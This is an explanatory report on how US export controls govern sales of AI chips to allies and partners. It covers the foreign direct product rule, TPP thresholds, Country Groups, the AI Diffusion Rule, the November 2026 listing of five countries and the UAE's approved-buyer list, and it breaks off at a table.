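# Selling AI chips to allies: how countries qualify and under what security conditions

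## What is being sold and who controls the sale

The United States uses export controls to decide which foreign buyers may have AI chips. These chips, also called accelerators, are processors built for the arithmetic needed to train and run AI models; Nvidia's H100 is a well-known example. US companies design most of the capable ones, and one Taiwanese company manufactures most of those designs. The controls also apply abroad, so a sale from Taiwan to Thailand can need US permission even if the chips never enter the United States.

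That permission comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. BIS writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods that also have military uses. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, the department can both license controlled goods and investigate violations. China is the main target. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justified the first controls on these chips by citing China's "military-civil fusion", a policy of using civilian technology to serve the armed forces. The controls also involve allies and partners because they are large customers and because chips sold to them can be sent on to other countries.

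BIS first restricted advanced AI chips as a class in October 2022, and widened the controls in October 2023. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into three tiers. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it planned to rescind and replace that rule. BIS never enforced it. In July 2026 BIS opened sales to the government and approved companies of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). An interim final rule, which takes effect while the public can still comment, followed on 19 November 2026. It formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, set limits on renting out computing power and required licences for five more countries.

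The newest documents use "SI", for super intelligence, where older ones use "AI". The change comes from the White House's Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), dated 29 September. The order changes the wording of new official documents but not existing regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*. SI has the same legal definition as AI, so an "advanced SI semiconductor" in the November 2026 rule is an AI chip. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported in December that some agencies still write "AI", so both terms will be in use for some time.

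### From chip to data centre

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. To train or run it, a computer multiplies and adds those numbers over and over, and most of these calculations do not depend on one another. An ordinary processor does a few at a time, while an accelerator has thousands of arithmetic units working in parallel, with fast memory stacked beside them so that they do not sit idle waiting for data.

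Few buyers use one chip alone. A typical server holds eight H100s, linked so that they can work on one model together, and draws about 10 kilowatts. Newer designs such as Nvidia's GB300 put 72 accelerators in a rack. A data centre connects hundreds or thousands of these machines over a fast internal network and supplies their electricity and cooling. Allowing for cooling, a site with 100 megawatts of power can run around 70,000 H100s. A country may therefore buy loose chips, servers or a finished data centre, and the controls have to cover all three.

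Nvidia designs the H100 chip in California. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures it with machines from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. The stacked memory comes largely from South Korea. Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, build the servers and ship them to the customer. AMD, Nvidia's main direct rival, also relies on TSMC, as do Google and Amazon for the accelerators they design. TSMC has begun to make advanced chips in Arizona, but Taiwan remains the centre of production.

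### How US law reaches a Taiwanese chip

The EAR applies to goods in the United States, to US-origin goods anywhere, and to foreign goods in which controlled US parts make up more than a set share of the value, usually a quarter. A chip made in Taiwan could fall outside all three categories, because it is foreign-made and a US design does not count as a part.

The foreign direct product rule closes that gap by applying the EAR to a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Chip designers use American design software, and every leading factory uses American machines to deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip, so in practice advanced chips meet this condition wherever they are made. The version for AI chips, section 734.9(h) of the EAR, adds conditions on the chip's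 performance and destination.

In 2022, the destination part mainly concerned China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* rewrote section 734.9(h) in January 2025 to cover the whole world. The November 2026 rule removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept that worldwide scope, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

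A chip can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. An H100 shipped from Taiwan to France needs no licence on account of its destination, but it remains subject to the EAR for the rest of its working life. A French owner who later wants to send it to Beijing must ask BIS for a licence.

BIS also relies on chip factories to enforce its controls. Since January 2025, chip fabricators and packagers have had to presume that certain advanced logic chips belong to the most tightly controlled class, according to an April notice (Bureau of Industry and Security 2026). They can overcome the presumption if, for example, BIS has approved the chip's designer. The presumption is meant to stop front companies from ordering AI chips under a false description. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule gave some designers fewer ways to overcome it, depending on where they or their parent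 companies are headquartered.

The same logic can apply to chips designed in China. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, reports that BIS warned in May 2025 that buying, moving or using specific advanced Chinese chips could bring criminal and administrative penalties. The argument is that Chinese designers probably also depended on US technology to get the chips made.

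Foreign companies obey the rules mostly for commercial reasons. TSMC cannot run its most advanced production lines without American equipment and servicing, and BIS can cut off a company that breaks the rules by placing it on the Entity List, which means others may supply it only under licence. Because the control relies on this dependence, it would weaken if another country could make comparable chips in quantity with its own tools, which is why the US government also restricts exports of chipmaking machinery.

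### Measuring a chip

To decide which chips count, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula doubles it because each step contains two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Manufacturers already count both operations in their data sheets, so multiplying the advertised operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length gives the same result. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles.

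The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. On 16-bit numbers it runs at half the speed, about 990 trillion operations per second, and 990 × 16 gives nearly the same TPP. Multiplying by the bit length keeps a chip from seeming twice as powerful simply because it is working with less precise numbers. If the results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts. Data sheets also advertise a speed twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros, but this figure does not count under the regulation.

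Since October 2023, the strictest class has covered data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough, a condition meant to catch smaller chips that a buyer could combine. The H100's TPP is more than three times the main threshold. Its predecessor, the A100, is just above the threshold at 4,992.

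Anyone can calculate TPP from a data sheet, and it can be summed across machines. But it measures only arithmetic performance, and memory speed often limits how fast a finished model answers users. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 controls, has a TPP of only about 2,370 but moves data in and out of memory faster than the original H100. The US government imposed a licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025.

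### One shipment through the system

Suppose a manufacturer in Taiwan has built 100 servers, each with eight H100s, for a data-centre company in Bangkok. The foreign direct product rule makes the servers subject to the EAR. Whether the manufacturer may ship them then depends on what they are, where they are going, who will receive them and how the recipient will use them.

The first step is to find the item's Export Control Classification Number, the code given to every controlled item. The H100 falls under 3A090, the entry for AI chips, and computers that contain such chips fall under 4A090. Some equipment with AI chips belongs under other entries because of another function, such as encryption. In the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine of those entries so that an AI chip stays controlled whatever equipment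 contains it.

Whether a chip needs a licence also depends on its destination. The EAR places countries in lettered Country Groups, and one country can belong to several. The A groups contain the more trusted countries, with A:5 the most favoured. The D groups contain countries that raise particular concerns: D:1 is for national security, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Morrison Foerster reports that AI chips now need a licence for countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5, and for the five countries that the November 2026 rule added. Thailand is one of the five, so the Bangkok order needs a licence unless something about the buyer changes that.

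If the Bangkok company had a US ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of owners), the exporter could sell to it without a licence, as long as it reported the sale. If the parent were Chinese, the exporter would need a licence even to deliver to Paris. The exporter must also check the buyer against the Entity List.

Even if a sale passes every other test, the exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will serve certain military or weapons purposes. Since November, it has also needed one if it knows that they will give a company from China, Macau or another D:5 country remote use of more than 12 million TPP. The Bangkok order totals about 12.7 million TPP (800 × 15,832), so renting all of it to one Chinese customer would exceed that threshold. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and an exporter who avoids finding out is not protected.

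These steps lead to one of three outcomes. The shipment may need no licence, as with most sales to France. It may need one but qualify for a licence exception, a standing permission for exports that meet set conditions. The November rule abolished several exceptions that the AI Diffusion Rule had created and kept one for chips still being manufactured, which does not help customers who want to use the chips. If no exception applies, the exporter applies for a licence. According to the text of the EAR on CustomsMobile, current to 26 August 2026, the application must include a purchase order and the total TPP, and BIS will generally approve no more than the quantity on the order.

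Officials can approve exports that require a licence. Each licence requirement has a review policy, which may set a presumption of approval, case-by-case review or a presumption of denial. Changing that policy can matter as much as changing the list of countries. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, while keeping the licence requirement.

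Export controls still apply after delivery. The Bangkok company may need a separate licence to ship the servers to Vietnam (a re-export) or to sell them to another Thai firm (an in-country transfer). It is responsible for seeking that licence, even if it has never dealt with an American company.

### Allies, partners and safe destinations

A treaty ally, such as Japan or a NATO member, has a mutual defence agreement with the United States. Partners, including the UAE, Singapore and India, work closely with the United States without such an agreement.

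The export rules do not follow this line. Thailand has been a treaty ally since 1954 and now needs licences, while India and the UAE are in A:5. Some of the difference reflects diplomacy and investment, but it is also justified because a defence treaty covers what governments will do in a war, whereas the risk with chips lies mostly with companies. A loyal government may know little about what a trading firm in its capital does with a few hundred servers.

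The most obvious danger is resale. Chips are small for their value, they work as well in Shenzhen as in Bangkok, and a buyer can resell them through a chain of companies that is hard to trace. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, gives a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" as the reason for singling out its five countries.

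An operator can also give a forbidden user access to chips without moving them, by renting them out over the internet. For years this was lawful. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this to a 2009 BIS opinion that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR. Data centres in friendly countries can also be attacked. Intruders may want the models on the machines more than the machines themselves, since a stolen model can be copied at no cost.

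BIS grants a licence based on how a government behaves at the time, but the chips keep working for years afterwards. When Turkey, a NATO member and an A:5 country, took delivery of Russian air-defence missiles in 2019, Washington expelled it from the F-35 fighter programme and could withhold aircraft not yet delivered. The United States has no comparable control over servers already running abroad, though it can refuse the next order. The November rule includes an explicit warning that countries that tolerate evasion may face new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system.

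## How countries are sorted

BIS sorts countries that want AI chips using lists, some of them older than AI chips, and explains only some of its choices. The US government has never published a system for scoring these countries. Six criteria recur in the rules and in the arguments about them: alliance with the United States, membership of export control regimes, the quality of a country's own export controls, ties to China, a record of diversion, and usefulness to US foreign policy. Some of these criteria are in the regulations, while others can only be inferred from which countries are on each list.

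### Which criteria are in the law

Export control regimes are groups of governments that agree on common lists of sensitive goods. The four main ones are the Wassenaar Arrangement (conventional arms and civilian goods with military uses), the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Australia Group (chemical and biological weapons) and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Country Groups A:1 to A:4 broadly match these regimes' memberships. Group A:5 matters more for AI chips, and BIS chooses its members by its own judgement. It added India in 2018, although India belongs to only three of the regimes, and the UAE in July 2026, although the UAE belongs to none.

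Country Group D:5 in the regulations follows the arms embargoes that the State Department administers. D:1 consists largely of communist and formerly communist countries, and D:4 covers much of the Middle East because of old concerns about missiles. BIS reused D:1 and D:4 when it widened the chip controls in October 2023, so exports of AI chips to Saudi Arabia began to require licences because the country is in D:4.

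Ties to China are a written criterion for companies but not for countries. Since November 2023, a licence requirement has applied to firms from China, Macau and other D:5 countries wherever they operate, and BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it still applied, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). No regulation sets a level of Chinese investment or trade above which a country loses access, though Chinese demand for computing power helps to explain some of the choices in 2026.

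BIS considered the quality of a country's own controls when it sorted countries under the AI Diffusion Rule. It said in the rule that the favoured destinations had governments that took measures against diversion, and companies likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. STR Trade's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* describes the rule's aim as access for places willing to accept safety and security conditions. But BIS published no assessment of any country, so an excluded government could not see where it had fallen short.

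Diversion became an explicit reason for listing countries in November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added five countries and cited the risk of diversion. BIS can find such a risk without showing that anyone in the country has diverted a chip. In the rule, BIS also warns about tolerating evasion, so a government's behaviour counts too. The possible penalties include import restrictions, which would affect much more than chips.

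Foreign policy is the broadest criterion and the hardest to test. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the legal basis for the chip controls, allows the government to restrict exports where necessary to significantly further US foreign policy, but does not define what meets that standard. The November rule lets the Commerce Secretary add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The rule's origins were also political. BIS (2026) stated in a press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release.

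None of the rules makes alliance with the United States a criterion. Taiwan and Ireland were among the favoured destinations in 2025 without a US defence treaty, while Poland was left out despite having one. Thailand and Brazil both faced new licence requirements in November 2026, although each has a defence treaty with the United States. Brazil has been a party to the Rio Treaty, a mutual defence pact for the Americas, since 1947. An alliance probably helps a country's case, but a government cannot rely on it.

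### The three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office. Exporters would have had to comply from 15 May 2025, according to an alert on the legal news site JD Supra, but the Trump administration announced two days earlier that it would scrap the rule.

Earlier rules listed the countries to which exports needed a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule instead required a licence to export the most capable chips to any country, with exceptions for countries and companies that BIS trusted.

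1. Check whether the destination was one of the 18 favoured ones. Six were outside Europe: Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. The other 12 were the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland.
2. If it was, check the buyer's headquarters and ultimate parent. A buyer that was both located and headquartered among the 18 could use a licence exception, with no limit on quantity. A Polish company's data centre in Frankfurt could not, because its parent was in Poland.
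3. If the destination or the parent was outside the 18, check for Macau and Country Group D:5. A connection to either put the buyer in the barred tier, where BIS would presume that it should refuse a licence.
4. Everyone else fell into the middle tier. Small orders and specially approved companies had routes of their own. Other buyers needed a licence, which BIS would review favourably until the country had used up its national allocation.

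The middle tier included most of the world, grouping Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India and Singapore with countries that had hardly any security relationship with the United States. A government could have enlarged its allocation by signing an agreement with the United States on security standards, but this would not have moved it into the top tier.

BIS gave no country-by-country reasons for choosing the 18, so they can only be inferred from the list. It includes every other member of the G7 and of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. It also includes the places the United States depends on to make chips: Taiwan for manufacturing, the Netherlands and Japan for machinery, and South Korea for memory. Restricting sales to them would have been awkward, since Washington needed their help to keep chipmaking equipment away from China. Ireland fits less easily, but it may have been included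 because many American technology companies have their European headquarters and large data centres there.

### The November 2026 system

The rule of 19 November went back to naming the countries to which exports need a licence. It also ended an eighteen-month period in which the AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations but BIS declined to enforce it. Morrison Foerster says it was unclear during that time which parts of the rule still applied. The May guidance on Chinese-owned companies had resolved only one of those questions.

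An exporter now has to check the destination against two lists. The restored list consists of the countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5, which cover China, Russia, Vietnam, much of Central Asia and much of the Middle East. In the 2023 version, BIS exempted countries on that list if they were also in A:5 or the slightly less favoured A:6. This exempted Israel, which is in both D:4 and A:6.

The other list is new and consists of Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, plus any country the Commerce Secretary adds. BIS named these five individually and did not change their Country Groups. Singapore is still in A:6, which helps it with other goods but not with AI chips.

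If a country is on neither list, the destination alone does not trigger a licence requirement. The exporter must still check who owns the buyer and what the buyer will do with the chips, whether the buyer is in Tokyo or Jakarta.

The table runs five countries through both systems.

| Country | Tie to the United States | Regimes joined (of four) | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Country Group that matters now | Licence for the destination since November 2026? |
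|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Treaty ally | 4 | Favoured: licence exception | A:5 | No |
| Poland | Treaty ally | 4 | Middle tier: licence, within a national allocation | A:5 | No |
| India | Partner | 3 | Middle tier: licence, within a national allocation | A:5 | No |
| Saudi Arabia | Partner | 0 | Middle tier: licence, within a national allocation | D:4 | Yes |
| Singapore | Partner | 0 | Middle tier: licence, within a national allocation | A:6, but named individually | Yes |

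Only Japan has the same standing in both systems. Poland and India moved from the middle tier to free access because BIS returned to older lists on which both were already in good standing, so neither had to change its controls. Saudi Arabia needed a licence before the AI Diffusion Rule, would have needed one under it and needs one now. Singapore lost the most compared with the 2023 system, under which its buyers needed no licence for the destination.

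The table also shows that regime membership alone explains little about how a country is treated. Poland belongs to all four regimes but was in the middle tier. Singapore and Saudi Arabia belong to none, yet before November 2026 Saudi Arabia needed licences and Singapore did not. Taiwan cannot join the regimes because most governments do not recognise it as a state, but BIS still favoured it in 2025.

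### What happens to an application

Depending on the review policy, needing a licence can mean anything from a few months of paperwork to a near-certain refusal.

In its 2023 rule, BIS reserved its harshest policy, a presumption of denial, for Macau, D:5 countries and companies headquartered in any of them. It reviewed applications from the remaining D:1 and D:4 countries more favourably. In November 2025, for example, the Commerce Department approved a large sale of Nvidia chips to Humain, a state-owned Saudi company, even though Saudi Arabia stayed on the licence list.

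In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced case-by-case review for chip exports to China and Macau. The review covers Nvidia's H200, which succeeded the H100 and has more and faster memory, as well as equivalent and less advanced products. It does not cover newer, more capable chips. Buyers in Shenzhen and Singapore both have to apply for a licence for an H200, but the Shenzhen buyer no longer faces a presumption of refusal.

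The summary of the November rule announces the licence requirement for the five added countries but gives no presumption of approval or denial. Exporters who plan to supply computing power remotely to Chinese companies face case-by-case review. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, stresses that the requirement is not a general embargo and lets Washington approve or refuse each sale based on its own view of national security and foreign policy. That is accurate, but it gives little assurance to a buyer who has to order chips, power equipment and a building at the same time.

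A 1995 executive order requires the agencies involved to resolve a licence application, or refer it to the president, within 90 days. This period can be paused while officials wait for information from the applicant, so a difficult case can take much longer.

### The split within the European Union

The AI Diffusion Rule put ten EU members among the 18 favoured destinations: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. It left out the other 17, including Portugal, Greece, Austria, the Baltic states and Poland, which at the time spent a larger share of its economy on defence than any other NATO member.

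The European commissioners for technology and trade, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, expressed concern in a joint statement on the day BIS issued the rule about its limits on selected member states and their companies. They argued that selling chips to the whole EU without restriction was in America's interest, and called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". They had already raised the matter with the outgoing administration and planned to raise it with the next one.

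The Commission had a legal argument as well as a diplomatic one. Goods move freely within the EU, and EU law lets most civilian goods with military uses move between member states without an export licence. But US law would have treated a server sent from Germany to Poland as a re-export that needed American permission.

Favouring Germany over other EU members would not have stopped smuggling through countries with weaker controls. Because goods move freely inside the EU, a smuggler could have bought chips in Germany and shipped them from whichever country checked least. The United States did have reason to worry about uneven enforcement. Member states enforce export controls themselves, and they differ in staff, experience and attitudes to China. Hungary, for instance, had courted Chinese investment for years. The defensible options were to judge the EU as a single market or to judge each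 buyer separately.

Poland's exclusion from the list is the hardest to defend. Poland belonged to the same alliance and export control regimes as Germany, and BIS pointed to no failure in its controls. The most likely explanation is that BIS wanted a short list and gave priority to countries with large AI industries or a role in making chips. Poland had neither on the scale of the others. That may be a sensible way to decide where the largest data centres should go, but Polish officials could reasonably read the exclusion as a judgement on their country's reliability.

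Other governments and the industry also protested, and Morrison Foerster describes these protests as background to the decision not to enforce the rule. Nvidia and other American companies had campaigned hard against it, and the new administration had its own reasons to drop a Biden-era policy, so the decision can't simply be credited to the Commission. None of the five countries that BIS added in 2026 is in the EU.

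### Why these five countries

Before November 2026, none of the five was in A:5, BIS's most trusted group, or in D:1, D:4 or D:5, the groups for countries it had marked as a concern. Companies in the five could buy AI chips without a licence. Vietnam did not need adding because it was already in D:1. But the Philippines, Mexico and many other countries were in much the same position as the five and stayed off the list, so something else must have set the five apart.

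Much of the explanation for the four Southeast Asian countries is Megaspeed, a cloud computing firm based in Singapore that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and set up data centres around the region. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, reports allegations that the company channelled more than $7.5 billion of chip shipments to Chinese firms through subsidiaries. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The rule came eight days after a scandal broke over Nvidia's links with Megaspeed.

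Later enforcement has targeted roughly the same countries. On 23 November BIS added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List, three of them with Megaspeed in their names, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに* (2026). Megaspeed also has a subsidiary in Indonesia, where police raided its office in an inquiry the FBI had requested. Ang cites a report that they found server racks with the chips missing.

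Cooperation did not keep these countries off the list. Malaysia had required permits to export or transship US-made AI chips since July 2025, and three days before BIS announced its rule, the Malaysian trade ministry said it was checking with customs whether chips had left the country lawfully. Indonesia had carried out the raid. If the quality of domestic controls had been the main criterion, these steps should have counted in the countries' favor. BIS may have judged that they came too late, or that requiring permits was not the same as enforcing them, but it has not explained which.

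Brazil does not fit the Megaspeed explanation. Queiroz points out that BIS named no Brazilian company and offered no evidence of diversion in Brazil, and concludes that the listing is a precaution. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) makes the same complaint and suggests that the most likely reason is a project at the port of Pecém, in the northeastern state of Ceará, where ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has a large data centre under construction. Souza, in *Data center no Brasil*, also treats that project as the main reason for the rule, which on this reading targets the computing power that Brazil hopes to sell abroad.

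That explanation is plausible but incomplete. ByteDance has its headquarters in China, so it already needed a licence to take delivery of AI chips in Brazil. The new listing matters if another company, such as a Brazilian operator, buys the chips and lets ByteDance use them. The November rule restricts this kind of remote access everywhere, but exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show. A data centre that ran TikTok's recommendations could therefore have fallen outside the rule. But BIS attached that exemption to the remote access control, while the licence requirement for Brazil applies to the delivery of the chips.

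InfoMoney's *Plano bilionário da ByteDance no Ceará esbarra em restrições dos EUA; entenda* (2026) reported on 3 December that, within weeks, the licence requirement had led banks to reconsider a $1.2 billion loan for ByteDance's project, while construction continued.

But a country list also covers buyers with no connection to China, so it is a very broad way to reach Pecém, if that was BIS's target. Brazil's science ministry plans to spend about 1 billion reais on AI computing at the national scientific computing laboratory, and may need thousands of accelerators for it. Queiroz notes that the licence requirement applies equally to public institutions and private companies. Brazil's government could have the money and a chosen supplier and still have to wait for a decision in Washington, while an American company, which is exempt, could go ahead with a data centre in the same city.

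### Singapore's reply

Two Singaporean ministries, one for digital development and one for energy, trade and industry, responded with a joint statement within hours of the announcement on 16 November. They called the country a "trusted international business hub" with a strong rule of law and said it does not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws, including export controls.

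Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, reports that the ministries were discussing the rule's scope and implementation with US officials and looking for ways to "facilitate trusted access" for Singaporean companies. In their statement, the ministries did not ask Washington to withdraw the rule. Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, used the same phrase, "trusted access", in San Francisco the next day. Asked whether the Megaspeed affair had damaged relations, Teo said people should look at the whole relationship, not at one part of it, according to Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*.

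Singapore's home affairs ministry was less conciliatory. It said it had repeatedly asked the US Justice Department and the FBI for help with Singapore's investigation into possible false declarations in the purchase of servers, and had received little. The case also involves Super Micro, an American server maker with an office in Singapore. If the ministry is right, the US government was penalising Singapore for its diversion risk after doing little to help it investigate that risk.

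The complaint deserves some weight, but it does not fully answer the American concern. Singapore is investigating false declarations, which break Singaporean law. The ministries promised to act against those "who flout our laws", but a company could pay its taxes, describe its servers truthfully and still send them to a buyer whom US rules forbid, without breaking those laws. Singapore may be as well governed as it says and still be a convenient place from which to divert chips, because so much legitimate trade passes through it.

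Thailand and Indonesia reacted more quietly. Kirida Bhaopichitr, Thailand's vice minister for commerce, said the country was "prepared" and would look more closely at companies, especially data centres, because it did not want to become a transshipment hub for goods bound for China. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies about its likely effects. Mild replies make sense for governments that want to get off the list, since the Commerce Department decides who is on it.

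### A fixed list or a decision each time

The main argument for a fixed list is that it lets buyers plan. A data centre takes years to finance and build, and its owners commit to land and electricity long before the chips arrive. If they know their country is on the free list, they can use that to secure loans. A fixed list also treats everyone in a country alike, leaves less room for lobbying and spares BIS from examining thousands of harmless orders. Buyers in Japan and Poland get these benefits now.

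The lists have not stayed fixed for long. BIS dropped its list of 18 favoured allies four months after naming them. For the five countries added in 2026, the licence requirement began three days after the announcement, with a conditional 30-day allowance for shipments already on their way. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, two months after it took effect. Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the American data centre company Digital Realty, pointed out the day after the announcement that it was "still an interim rule". Operators have to comply now without knowing what the final version will require.

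Case-by-case review is likely to be more accurate than sorting buyers by country, because an official with a file on the buyer knows more than the buyer's country alone can show. The official could approve the Brazilian laboratory and refuse a new trading company with no visible customers. Review also lets the government respond when a buyer's ownership or behaviour changes, and ask for security measures in return for approval.

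Flexible decisions also have drawbacks. They take time, and a company with good lawyers and contacts in Washington will usually cope better than a small one. A government that can approve or refuse each sale can also use that power for purposes that have little to do with preventing diversion, and a refused buyer may never learn why. Because the Commerce Secretary can add countries to a list, those not on any list face some of this uncertainty too.

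The evidence from both systems favours a fixed list for the most and least trusted countries. Few people would want BIS to examine every Japanese order, and case-by-case review of Russian orders would mostly waste officials' time. Fixed lists work badly for the countries in between, which included Poland and Singapore in 2025 and include Singapore and Brazil now. These countries have both reliable and unreliable buyers, so any label for a whole country will be wrong about many of them. When Singapore asks for "trusted access", it is in effect asking Washington to sort Singapore's companies instead of the country as a whole.

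## How individual companies qualify

BIS already classifies companies as well as countries, though not in the way Singapore would like. Officials can ask who owns a company, who its customers are and how it secures its buildings, and they can withdraw permission from one company without penalising others in the same country. A company that hopes to buy more chips also has a reason to keep its promises about the ones it has already bought.

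BIS sorts companies in three ways. It requires licences for sales to companies with a parent in China or another embargoed country, wherever those companies operate. It approves some companies in advance, so that suppliers don't need a licence for each shipment. And it exempts American companies from a licence requirement that applies to their local competitors.

### Companies with a Chinese parent

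Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply AI chips to any company that has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent does. The rule applies wherever the data centre is, so it covers one in Kuala Lumpur that belongs to a company in Beijing.

The test depends on where a company is headquartered, not where it is registered. Many Chinese technology companies are registered outside China. Alibaba is registered in the Cayman Islands but headquartered in Hangzhou, so an exporter needs a licence to supply an Alibaba subsidiary in Malaysia or Germany.

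In 2025 it became unclear whether this requirement still applied. BIS had originally placed it among the controls on particular users, but the AI Diffusion Rule moved the part covering the most capable chips to a different section of the EAR, as part of the new worldwide licence requirement. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and some exporters wondered whether the older requirement had lapsed too. Quartz (2026) reported that the issue was whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had been able to acquire high-end processors.

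BIS said on 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, that the license requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule had never covered it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* says exporters therefore cannot rely on a buyer's address in Singapore, Malaysia or the UAE.

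The guidance let "bona fide operators" of data centres who otherwise complied with the EAR keep using, storing, servicing and disposing of their existing chips "until further notice". The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out that BIS did not define a bona fide operator or give a timeline. A Chinese-owned data centre that had bought chips during the year of confusion could keep running them, but its owner could not be sure whether it qualified for this relief or how long it would last.

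The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since used the same test in further controls. Its January 2026 policy on chip sales to China requires applicants to list remote users whose ultimate parent is headquartered in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran (Federal Register, 2026). BIS also called its November limits on remote access "a logical extension" of existing controls, since Chinese-owned companies already needed a licence to receive the chips themselves.

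### Approval in advance

A validated end user is a company that BIS has vetted once, so that its suppliers can ship controlled goods to it without a separate licence for each shipment. BIS began the programme in 2007 for civilian companies in China. In autumn 2024 it created a version for data centres in countries where AI chip exports required a licence, except those under a US arms embargo. Operators had to describe their owners, customers and security arrangements, and let US officials inspect their sites. A committee drawn from several departments decided which to approve.

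In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS replaced this version with two others. A universal validated end user could build data centres in most of the world with one approval, within limits on the share of its computing power in each country. Only companies whose headquarters and ultimate parent were in the United States or one of the 18 favoured destinations could apply. A national validated end user needed a separate approval for each country, but companies from anywhere outside Macau and D:5 could apply. Microsoft could have used a single approval for data centres in Poland, India and Brazil, whereas an Indian cloud company would have needed three for the same sites.

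Under this system, a company in a middle-tier country could have qualified on its own merits, which a country list alone doesn't allow. But BIS abandoned the rule before exporters had to comply with most of it, so nobody knows how quickly officials would have processed applications or how many local companies would have passed.

BIS can also withdraw approval. In December 2024 it removed companies from the validated end user programme, and published the removals together with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), a set of tighter chip controls. In 2025 it announced that it would end validated end user status for the Chinese factories of the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix. BIS described that decision as closing a loophole, not punishing misconduct, so approved companies could lose their status even if they follow the rules.

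### The UAE rule of July 2026

BIS has gone further with the UAE than with any other country in combining a country's status with approval of individual companies. Its rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, took effect on 10 July 2026. It removed the UAE from country groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and D:4 (missiles) and added it to A:5.

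The UAE's move from D:4 to A:5 relaxed controls on many goods. For example, exporters can now use a licence exception to show a missile-controlled drone at a UAE defence fair, which they could not do before. In July, BIS was enforcing its country-based licence requirement for AI chips only for D:1, D:4 and D:5, so the move would have exempted the UAE entirely. BIS instead kept the requirement for the UAE specifically, with exemptions for the government and approved companies. As a result, although the UAE is in the same Country Group as Japan, an ordinary company in Dubai needs a licence for chips that a similar company in Osaka can buy without one.

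The approved buyers appear on a new list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR. Some can also use Strategic Trade Authorization, a licence exception for many other sensitive goods. A company building a data centre might use it to import thermal cameras for guarding the site.

| Approved buyers | AI chips without a licence | Strategic Trade Authorization | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces | Yes | Yes | Excludes state-owned companies, contractors and grantees |
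| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | Approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | No expiry date |

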